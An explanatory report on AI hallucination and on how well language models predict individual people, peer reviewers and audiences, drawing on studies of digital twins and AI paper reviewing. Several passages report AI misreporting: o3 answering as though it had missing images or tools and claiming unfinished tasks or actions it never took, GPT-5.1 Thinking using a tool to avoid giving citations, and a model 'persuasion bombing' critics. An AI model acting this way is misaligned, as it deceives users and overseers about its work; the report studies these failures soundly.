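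The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since. These numbers can't show whether models have become more or less reliable, because the number of cases can rise if lawyers use AI more and judges look harder for fake citations, even while each new model invents fewer citations.

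Giving a model access to real documents reduces the need to invent sources but doesn't eliminate hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search for documents before answering.

### When the model lacks an input

A user may ask about a picture or document that never reached the model. To test how models respond, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about images. It also gave models web research tasks with broken browsing tools, and programming tasks made impossible by an obstacle such as missing network access. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, which includes any answer that misrepresented what the model had done.

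| What was missing | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 87% | 9% |
| Working browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Something essential to a programming task | 47% | 17% |

The older model usually answered as though it had the image. Similarly, if the writer tries to attach four of the reviewer's past reviews but the upload fails, a model like o3 might well report that the reviews "consistently ask for shorter openings". This would be harder to notice than a claim with no stated basis, because the writer believes the model has read the reviews.

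OpenAI also says that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had finished tasks when it had not, or made up past experiences. For example, a model might say "I compared your draft with her earlier reviews" when it had never opened those reviews.

Training probably explains much of the fall in these rates. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including ones with broken tools or missing content, and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. This agrees with the earlier experiments on rewarding abstention.

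Progress was greatest on tests that closely resembled this training. Deceptive answers about missing images fell by nine-tenths, while failures to abstain on AbstentionBench fell by about a sixth, from 56% to 47%. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model can learn to detect missing images without becoming equally good at detecting other missing information.

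OpenAI found two new behaviours it considered deceptive in a later model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. The model asked for unnecessary confirmation and used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI added checks for both behaviours when it tested GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Whether readers notice

Invented references often survive human review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Reviewers and editors rarely look up every reference, so these figures mainly reflect a lack of checking and don't measure how many of the references would have fooled a careful checker.

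Fluent wording may discourage people from checking at all. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* argues that readers take plausible language as a sign of truth because a model's answer looks much like a human judgement expressed in words. The essay calls this "epistemia". Its argument is not experimental evidence, but it is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts.

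Challenging the model may not help. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model produced more persuasive arguments instead of correcting itself, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". A writer who asks a model to justify its claim about the reviewer may similarly get the same guess with better arguments.

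### From checkable questions to a reviewer's taste

Claude Fable 5.2 answers only about 12% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, mainly because it knows most of the answers. It doesn't know a reviewer's private taste that nobody has recorded, so its hallucination rate of about 57% is more relevant to how often it would invent one.

Even that rate can understate how often a model invents knowledge when its guesses are often right. Suppose a model has no information about 100 reviewers, 70% of whom dislike long introductions. It claims that 50 of them do and declines to answer about the other 50. If the first 50 are typical, 35 of the claims are right and 15 are wrong. AA-Omniscience's formula leaves out the 35 lucky guesses and divides the 15 errors by the remaining 65 questions, which gives a hallucination rate of 23%. But the model invented knowledge about 50 of the 100 reviewers. The two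 figures are close only when lucky guesses are rare, as they are with birthdays.

A model may also be more or less willing to guess about people than about technical facts. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% shows that a leading model can decline most questions it can't answer, at least when they are about law, health or software. None of these tests asked about private tastes, so it is unknown whether the model would be as cautious about a reviewer. The shopping assistant described earlier is a closer comparison. When a listing didn't specify a feature, the assistant usually claimed after RLHF that the product had it, but it was a small, old model.

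In the missing-image test, the model also had nothing to base an answer on. But unlike "What does this reviewer dislike?", a question about an image gives the model a clear sign that something is absent.

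## How well models describe and predict individual people

Questions about a chatbot's own user are closer to the question about the reviewer. The chatbot often has a few facts about the person, but nothing marks where those facts end. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a test of this situation, and runs it on 12 models.

The test had 150 user profiles of 15 attributes each, but the model saw only three facts per user, usually a job and one or two hobbies. One user, for example, mentioned working as a software engineer, going rock climbing and owning a cat that had knocked over a cup of coffee. The model had to write the user a dating profile, plan a weekend trip, write a recommendation letter, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's home and say what stresses the user most. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616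 claims and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Example of a claim | What the user had revealed | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates a fact | The user enjoys rock climbing | An "amazing" climbing trip last weekend | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step from a fact | The user might be a night owl | Still watching anime at 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype: applies a group's tendency to the individual | The user's home has a modern, functional design | Works as a software engineer | 10.5% |
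| Fabricated: has no basis | The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Goes climbing and has a cat | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues count stereotypes and fabrications as unsupported claims. The share of claims that were unsupported ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with an average of 41.6%. The labels depend only on the three revealed facts, so a guess that happens to match the rest of the profile still counts as unsupported, as with confabulation. As a check, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

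### Do the tasks ask for invention?

A model that has only three facts to put in a recommendation letter may have little choice but to invent more. Every model was also instructed to "be specific and personalized", which adds to the pressure. Two tasks invite guesses by asking what the model *thinks* the user's home looks like or what it *thinks* stresses the user. The judge also counted claims that the request implied, such as that a user who wanted a weekend itinerary was planning a trip. Sun and colleagues accept that their rates are an upper bound for tasks of this kind.

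| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Unsupported in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Recommendation letter | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Weekend itinerary | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the top rate as 59%.) The objection applies well to the recommendation letter, because such letters usually praise specific achievements, and the models wrote that users had "mentored junior colleagues". It applies less well to the dating profile, because a short profile can use the climbing and the cat, and the rate there was among the lowest. Choosing a gift requires no invention, since a climber can get climbing equipment, yet more than a quarter of the claims in that task were unsupported.

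The researchers also gave the models the same three facts and asked them to list what they could reasonably infer, marking each item as stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect, so the objection is right that the way a user asks matters a great deal. But few people ask a chatbot for a list of inferences. A writer's question about how the reviewer will react is more like the request about the user's home, because the answer has to go well beyond the facts.

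### Asking models to audit their own claims

After each task, the model sorted the claims in its own answer into the same four types. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest figure of any model, but the judge's figure for it was the highest, at 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 classed the most of its own claims as unsupported, 58.2%, and the judge's figure for it was 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that classed fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to have higher figures from the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

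That correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to +0.06, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Much of the pattern comes from two weak models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the correlation in the published figures shrinks to −0.33. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label strictly while others label almost any inference reasonable. If so, a low figure may only mean that the model labels leniently, and asking chatbots how much they made up would be a poor way to choose between them.

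A model's audit is more useful for comparing that model's own answers. When one answer had more unsupported claims than is typical for the model and another had fewer, the audit gave the first answer the higher figure 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. This rate was at least 74% for nine of the 12 models.

Chatbots with a memory can also carry their inventions into later conversations. In a pilot with only two users, GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The notes still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The instructions encouraged this growth by telling models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. Still, if a guess about the reviewer enters such a memory, it could later look like something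 the writer said.

### Five hundred answers from each person

Researchers have used digital twins to test whether thin evidence is the whole problem, in which case much more data about a person should solve it. A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed data about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Its 1,784 participants had already answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then took part in 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. GPT-4.1 received each participant's full record and answered the same new questions.

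The team measured accuracy for each answer as follows:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The table compares the full twins with three simpler methods. Its last column converts the accuracy into an average error on a scale from 1 to 7.

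| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers | Error on a 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 1.51 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 1.52 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 1.60 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 | 2.23 |

Random answers score 0.629 on accuracy, so the full twin's 0.748 does not mean that it is right three-quarters of the time. A model with no information about the person closes 88% of the gap between random answers and the full twin. Adding the person's 500 answers raises accuracy by only 0.014, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The gain over using demographics alone is not statistically significant.

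This happens because people tend to agree. Suppose every reviewer rates long introductions at either 2 or 3 out of 7. A model that predicts 2.5 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.92, even though it has no information about any individual reviewer. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a method that ignores the individual. The same is true when users test a model's claims for themselves.

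The correlations show a clearer benefit from personal data. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off, so the accuracy is the same, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. That order might be enough for an author choosing which of two reviewers to suggest, but not for one who needs to know how a particular reviewer will react.

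Even so, an average correlation of about 0.20 is weak, because squared it means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The team also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned down to zero.

### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on current issues. Each participant's twin received the full transcript of their interview. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, and did so again two weeks later.

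The twins, which ran on GPT-4o, matched their person's answers 68.85% of the time, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

That figure also needs a baseline, which a 2026 revision of the paper provides. The revision repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly fewer questions.

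| Prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original method divides a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On that measure, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75%, and the interview twin scores about 87%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and the person's own consistency each twin closes. The demographic twin closes about 5% of the gap, the interview twin 50%, and the twin given both the interview and survey answers 67%. The interviews therefore gave the model a good deal of information about individuals.

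The interviews were also fairly close in subject to the survey. Even after the team removed 27 questions that resembled the interview's own, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, and the twins still matched 67.1% of answers.

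But the interviews didn't help predict choices in five games in which participants divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, interview twins missed a person's choice by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 two weeks later, so they were at least partly stable. What people say about their lives may be a poor guide to how they act when something is at stake, including when they give a verdict as reviewers.

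Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They did so after designing the study and collecting its data, but before the 2026 revision.

### Correlating across questions or across people

Park and colleagues originally reported a correlation of 0.78 for personality, far above the 0.20 in the Columbia study. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how the two teams calculated correlations. To see how much the method matters, suppose three reviewers rate three features of a paper from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the average rating for everyone.

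| Feature | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Model's prediction for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear abstract | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Long introduction | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Jargon | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

One way to score the model is to correlate a single reviewer's three ratings with the model's three predictions, which gives 0.84 for Ana, 0.99 for Ben and 0.69 for Cleo. These correlations are high only because everyone prefers clear abstracts to jargon. The other way is to take a single feature and check whether the model predicts higher ratings for the reviewers who like it more. The model predicts that all three reviewers will rate long introductions 3, so it can't distinguish Ana, who hates them, from Cleo, who likes them. Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of zero.

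The same gap appears in real data. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested twins from several newer models and found medium to large correlations across questions, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins given only demographic information reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality, yet their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample average for everyone.

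### Why a fuller description adds so little

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer the best explanation so far of these results. They split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation

deviation = general tendency + question-specific preference + noise

Suppose reviewers rate long introductions at 3 on average and one reviewer rates them at 5, so her deviation is +2. If she rates everything half a point higher than other people do, 0.5 of that deviation is her general tendency. The other 1.5 is partly a liking for long introductions specifically and partly noise, meaning variation that would change if she rated them again.

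The team measured the noise using 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8% of the variation in deviations, question-specific preferences 54.8%, and general tendencies only 6.4%. Most of the variation is therefore stable but specific to particular questions. For example, a general description of someone probably wouldn't reveal that they like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.

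Given each person's other answers, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the variation in general tendencies but only about a tenth of the variation in question-specific preferences. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific variation. By analogy, one record of how the reviewer responded to a long introduction may be more useful for predicting her preferences than pages about her life and character.

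The relevance of the data about a person seems to matter more than its quantity. On ten questions about government policies, the twins recovered 13.4 of 55.7 percentage points of question-specific variation. On 29 questions outside that task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. Zhang and Ma similarly found that a twin given only the data most relevant to personality predicted personality nearly as well as one given everything. Relevance may also explain why the interview twins did well on a social survey and badly on the games.

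The models also fail to use some of the information they are given. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same personal records, and it explained two to three times as much of people's deviations as the language models did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression could learn from other participants' answers to each question, and the models saw none of those answers.

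The same reservation applies to the result that gave the paper its title. In four datasets, including the Columbia study, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model (76.9 versus 75.8 out of 100 in the Columbia data). The models may still be useful for new questions, which have no human average to use. But the result shows that a twin's high accuracy is no evidence that it has captured the individual. The interview twins are an exception, since they were ten percentage points more accurate than predicting the most common answer.

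Richer descriptions helped a little. In the Columbia data, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variation in deviations when it had no information about the person, 2.19% when it had demographics, and 4.44% when it had the full record. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants, the figure fell almost to zero, so the small effect is real.

Further training on people's answers made GPT-4.1's twins more varied but less like the people they represented. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the set of answers looked much more like a real population's. But the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71.

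### When the group profile replaces the person

When a model can't recover an individual's preferences, it often gives an answer that suits the person's group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured this with 14,000 people from 28 European countries. For each person, two models received 31 attributes, including age, country, income and 21 personal values, and then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

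The researchers used the real answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with that typical answer, but only at 0.28 with the actual person's answers. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.55 and 0.26. People's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the profiles contained more information about individuals than either model extracted.

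The models also exaggerated the differences between profiles. Among real people, the 31 attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. On the same scale, the figure was 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times as much. If a writer mentions that the reviewer is a 60-year-old statistician, a model might therefore portray her as far more typical of that group than she is.

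Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variation between individuals. When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times, its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers did after accounting for their profiles.

Models do not always exaggerate such differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and changed one attribute at a time. Changing whether the employee was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real 0.44. But the models still did no better than a formula that reproduced the averages and correlations in other employees' answers. On a combined measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, the formula scored 0.82,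 and the real answers of the same employees scored 0.89.

Studies of AI as a replacement for interviews have also found that it stereotypes groups and understates disagreement within them, according to Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that ran some of the studies. In MirageBench, Sun and colleagues included people who defied the expectations for their job, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights and knits. Models made fewer unsupported claims about these people than about those who fitted a stereotype (37.0% against 44.8%), perhaps because their unusual hobbies left the models less to fill in from stereotypes.

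In the Columbia study, the full twins' answers were closer to those of demographic twins (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people themselves (0.252). Peng and colleagues see this as a sign of stereotyping, but the test is a little harsh, because two sensible predictions will often both be near the average, and so closer to each other than to a real person's more scattered answers.

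Some twins pass a similar test. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins with the interview and survey data matched their own person 73% of the time and a twin with no personal data 64% of the time. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a prediction from demographics, by 3.6 percentage points. Twins built from a paragraph that participants had written about themselves agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. A writer can usually give a model something closer to that paragraph about a reviewer than to a two-hour interview.

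## How well models predict reviewers and audiences

A writer who asks a model how a paper will do in peer review might get the model's own score, a prediction of the average human score, or a prediction of what one particular reviewer will say. Studies often mix these up. If a model gives every paper 7 out of 10, its scores provide no information about human reviewers. Even a model that predicts average scores well may be unable to predict whether a particular reviewer will object to a long introduction.

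Most of the evidence comes from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences that publish reviews on the website OpenReview. The site hides the reviewers' identities (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025, *Pre-review to Peer review*). That makes it hard to link one person's reviews of different papers, and none of the peer-review studies below tests predictions about a named reviewer.

### The score a model gives

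In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read only the text, their averages for all the groups were between 7.0 and 7.2, so a 7 from either model did not indicate which group a paper belonged to. Half of these reviews also described figures that the models had not received.

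The two models Alharbi tested were already old at the time, and some newer models do not inflate their scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points above the human average, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points below it.

A paper's rating can depend more on which model reviews it than on the paper itself. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers. Their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and the share of papers they rated "weak accept" or higher ranged from 7% to 99%.

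Upgrading a model can reverse its verdict on the same paper, so a lower score on a draft may reflect only the upgrade. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions to two versions of Claude Opus, released about seven months apart. Opus 4.6 put 62% of them on the "accept" side of the scale, while Opus 5.5 put 10% there, and no paper moved up. In a smaller sample, Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

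Models also avoid extreme scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used a narrower range of scores than people did. In Guo's main sample, 20 models gave one of the two middle ratings in 473 of 475 reviews, while people did so in 60 of 72.

The models' written comments also differ from human ones. Li and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in each review by topic and found that nearly all the models complained less about clarity than people did. For GPT-5.4, clarity's share of complaints was 15 percentage points lower than for human reviewers. An overlong introduction would usually count as a clarity problem, so a model reviewing the draft might never mention it, even though the same model names long introductions first when asked what the reviewer dislikes.

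### The average human score

A model's scores can be much too high and still be useful if better papers get higher scores, but without that, even scores that are right on average are useless. In *Paper Circle*, Kumar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had four open models score about 50 ICLR 2024 papers. The largest model's overall ratings were only 0.2 points too high on average, but their correlation with the human ratings was −0.04. The other three models' correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.10. With so few papers, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

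Akella and colleagues found similarly weak correlations in a much larger sample. Five open models scored 26,391 papers from their titles, keywords and abstracts, and the best correlation with human scores was 0.153. In a second experiment, nine models read the full text. They missed the human score by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by only about 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers rated 7 or higher. A program that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern, so the smaller errors on highly rated papers don't show that the models are good at judging them.

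Results for commercial models are better. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's agreement with human reviewers was 0.36 on ICLR papers and 0.26 on NeurIPS papers, slightly higher than the reviewers' agreement with one another (0.34 and 0.24). The papers dated from 2021 to 2025, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the reviews in training. The four other models, which were smaller or open, agreed less with the reviewers.

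Small samples can make differences between models look larger or smaller than they are. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores correlated with the human average at 0.62, and another's at −0.01. With 50 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 correlation runs from about 0.41 to 0.77.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) used a larger sample of 504 ICLR 2026 papers and measured how close each score came to the average of a paper's other reviewers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and a human reviewer scored 0.835. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than the human, at 0.811 and 0.791. Like the accuracy measure for digital twins, this measure favours scores close to the average. Sonnet's scores also helped to predict the decisions, which is a better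 sign of skill. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Sonnet scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time.

Guo's study provides the strongest evidence so far. The models judged papers before the conference had decided on them, so they couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Memorisation is a concern because Claude Opus 5.5, given only titles, correctly named the first author of 27 of 60 already decided papers. The models estimated each undecided paper's percentile among all submissions. Guo compared these estimates with the average rating of two human reviewers, and used the paper's third reviewer as a benchmark.

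| Model | Papers | Model's correlation with two reviewers | Third reviewer's correlation with them | 95% interval for the model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.37 |

All three models' rankings of the papers agreed with those of two reviewers more closely than the third reviewer's did, though the interval for each model's advantage just includes zero. Part of the advantage could come from percentiles being finer than the reviewers' four-point scale. When Guo converted the percentiles to four levels, Opus 5.5's advantage was still 0.22, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.42. The best models of late 2026 therefore quite likely match other reviewers' rankings at least as well as a typical reviewer does. Guo has also registered tests against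 the conference's final decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

These rankings change less between model versions than the verdicts do. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, but the share of papers each would accept differed by 44 percentage points. A writer choosing between two drafts would probably do better to ask a model which is stronger than to ask for a score.

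Predicting the final decision is harder still. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models on thousands of past decisions and tested them on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Their best model correctly predicted the decision for 68.3% of ICLR papers, and the best general-purpose model they tried did so for 65.6%. A simple formula based on features such as length and the number of figure references reached 61.1%. For papers with middling ratings, where a writer would most want a forecast, all the models were close to chance. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, the conference accepted only 47% of the papers that the trained model marked "accept".

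### Confidence that doesn't follow accuracy

On conference review forms, reviewers rate their confidence in their assessment, and models tend to rate theirs high. Żurawicki and colleagues found that the models' confidence was biased upwards and varied little. Li and colleagues found that most models were more confident than human reviewers, including some models that gave harsher ratings than the humans did.

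Akella and colleagues found that models were no less confident when their scores were further from the human ones. The models typically reported confidence of 8 or 9 out of 10, whatever the error. When they had the full text instead of the abstract, their confidence rose and covered a narrower range, but large errors remained. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average error grew from 2.8 to 3.4 points.

This test is slightly unfair, since the form asks how sure a reviewer is of her own judgement, and an expert can be sure while expecting colleagues to disagree. Still, the result means that a model's confidence score of 9 on a draft review doesn't help predict what human reviewers will say.

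A model's confidence can be informative when researchers adjust it using known outcomes. After Konan and colleagues did this with their trained model, the model was at least 70% confident about roughly a third of the ICLR papers, and it was right about nearly 80% of those.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Reviewers disagree so much that even an ideal model would often mispredict their decisions. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to Konan and colleagues, one committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

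Konan and colleagues turned this result into a rough limit on accuracy by supposing that each paper has its own chance of acceptance. The average chance is 26%, and two committees disagree on 23% of papers. Under a distribution that fits these figures, a predictor that knew every paper's exact chance would get 83.3% of decisions right, or 80.2% if half the papers were accepted. They treat the limit as loose because it depends on a single past experiment. If the limit is about right, their model's 68.3% accuracy is about 60% of the way from coin-flipping to the 80.2% limit.

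Correlations have a similar limit, which psychologists have known about since the early twentieth century:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictions × reliability of ratings)

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between papers rather than differences between raters. Even a perfect predictor of a paper's quality can't have a correlation with the ratings above the square root of their reliability.

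In Guo's data on 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. If the reviewers are interchangeable, this implies a correlation of about 0.15 between any two reviewers' ratings.

| What the model predicts | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's rating | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Average of two reviewers | 0.26 | 0.51 |
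| Average of three reviewers | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Claude Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.44 was not far below the estimated maximum of 0.51, so better models can't improve much on it unless reviewers start to agree more.

The first row matters most to the writer. Only about 15% of the variation in one reviewer's ratings reflects a view of the paper that other reviewers share. The other 85% comes from her leniency, expertise, taste and mood, and from chance. Some of this is stable, and a model that had information about it could exceed the limit of 0.39. But a model that reads only the paper doesn't have that information, however good its judgement is.

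### Why audiences are easier

A claim about how a large audience will react on average is easier to get right than a claim about one reader, because individual differences partly cancel out in an average. If readers agreed with one another as little as ICLR reviewers do, the average rating of 100 readers would still have a reliability of about 0.95, and a model's predictions could reach a correlation of 0.97 with that average.

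Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In these experiments, researchers showed randomly chosen groups different texts and measured the effect as the difference between the groups' answers. GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training text. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

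However, GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of effects. Suppose it predicts that one message will raise support for a policy by 10 percentage points and another by 4, and the real effects are 5 and 2. The predictions rank the messages correctly and would correlate very well with the real effects, but a campaign that planned for a 10-point gain would get only half of it. The predictions were also less accurate for a separate set of very large studies that compared many ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour. Those studies more closely resemble the task of a writer choosing among several versions of an appeal.

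Headlines are an example of this harder problem. The website Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, asked language models which of two headlines had won. Models given only a prompt were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on the results of Upworthy's earlier tests reached about 82–84%. Newer models might do better from a prompt alone, but the gap suggests that records of this audience's behavior were much more useful than general knowledge about headlines.

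People find such predictions difficult too. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) reported that professional political campaigners were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade the public. So a model that does only slightly better than chance may still predict as well as an expert.

These studies all concern averages over many people. The prediction "Your audience will find the opening slow" could be a reasonable forecast for a magazine's 500 subscribers, but for a committee of five it is much closer to a claim about individuals, because one strong personality can change the outcome.

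### Reasons that evaluators give

People are often wrong about why they judge things as they do, so asking a reviewer what she likes may not reveal what drives her judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

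In another of their experiments, which is closer to reviewing, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and believed that these had lowered their opinion of him. But his accent and appearance were the same in both versions, so it was probably mainly their dislike of him that made these traits irritating. A reviewer who disliked a paper's argument could similarly come to feel that its introduction dragged, and report the introduction as the problem.

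Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders' guesses about what would influence people in these situations resembled the participants' own explanations. They concluded that both groups rely on shared assumptions about what usually causes what. Language models learn from text full of the same assumptions. A model's explanation of a reviewer's verdict could therefore match the reviewer's, even if neither identifies the real cause.

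When the evaluator is itself a language model, its stated reasons can be just as incomplete. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain their choice. The researchers added a made-up label to each text, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. If the labels had no influence, swapping them would not change how often a model chose a given text. Some of the largest shifts in the models' choices were for short stories.

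| Judge | Labels | Shift towards the favoured label, in percentage points | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
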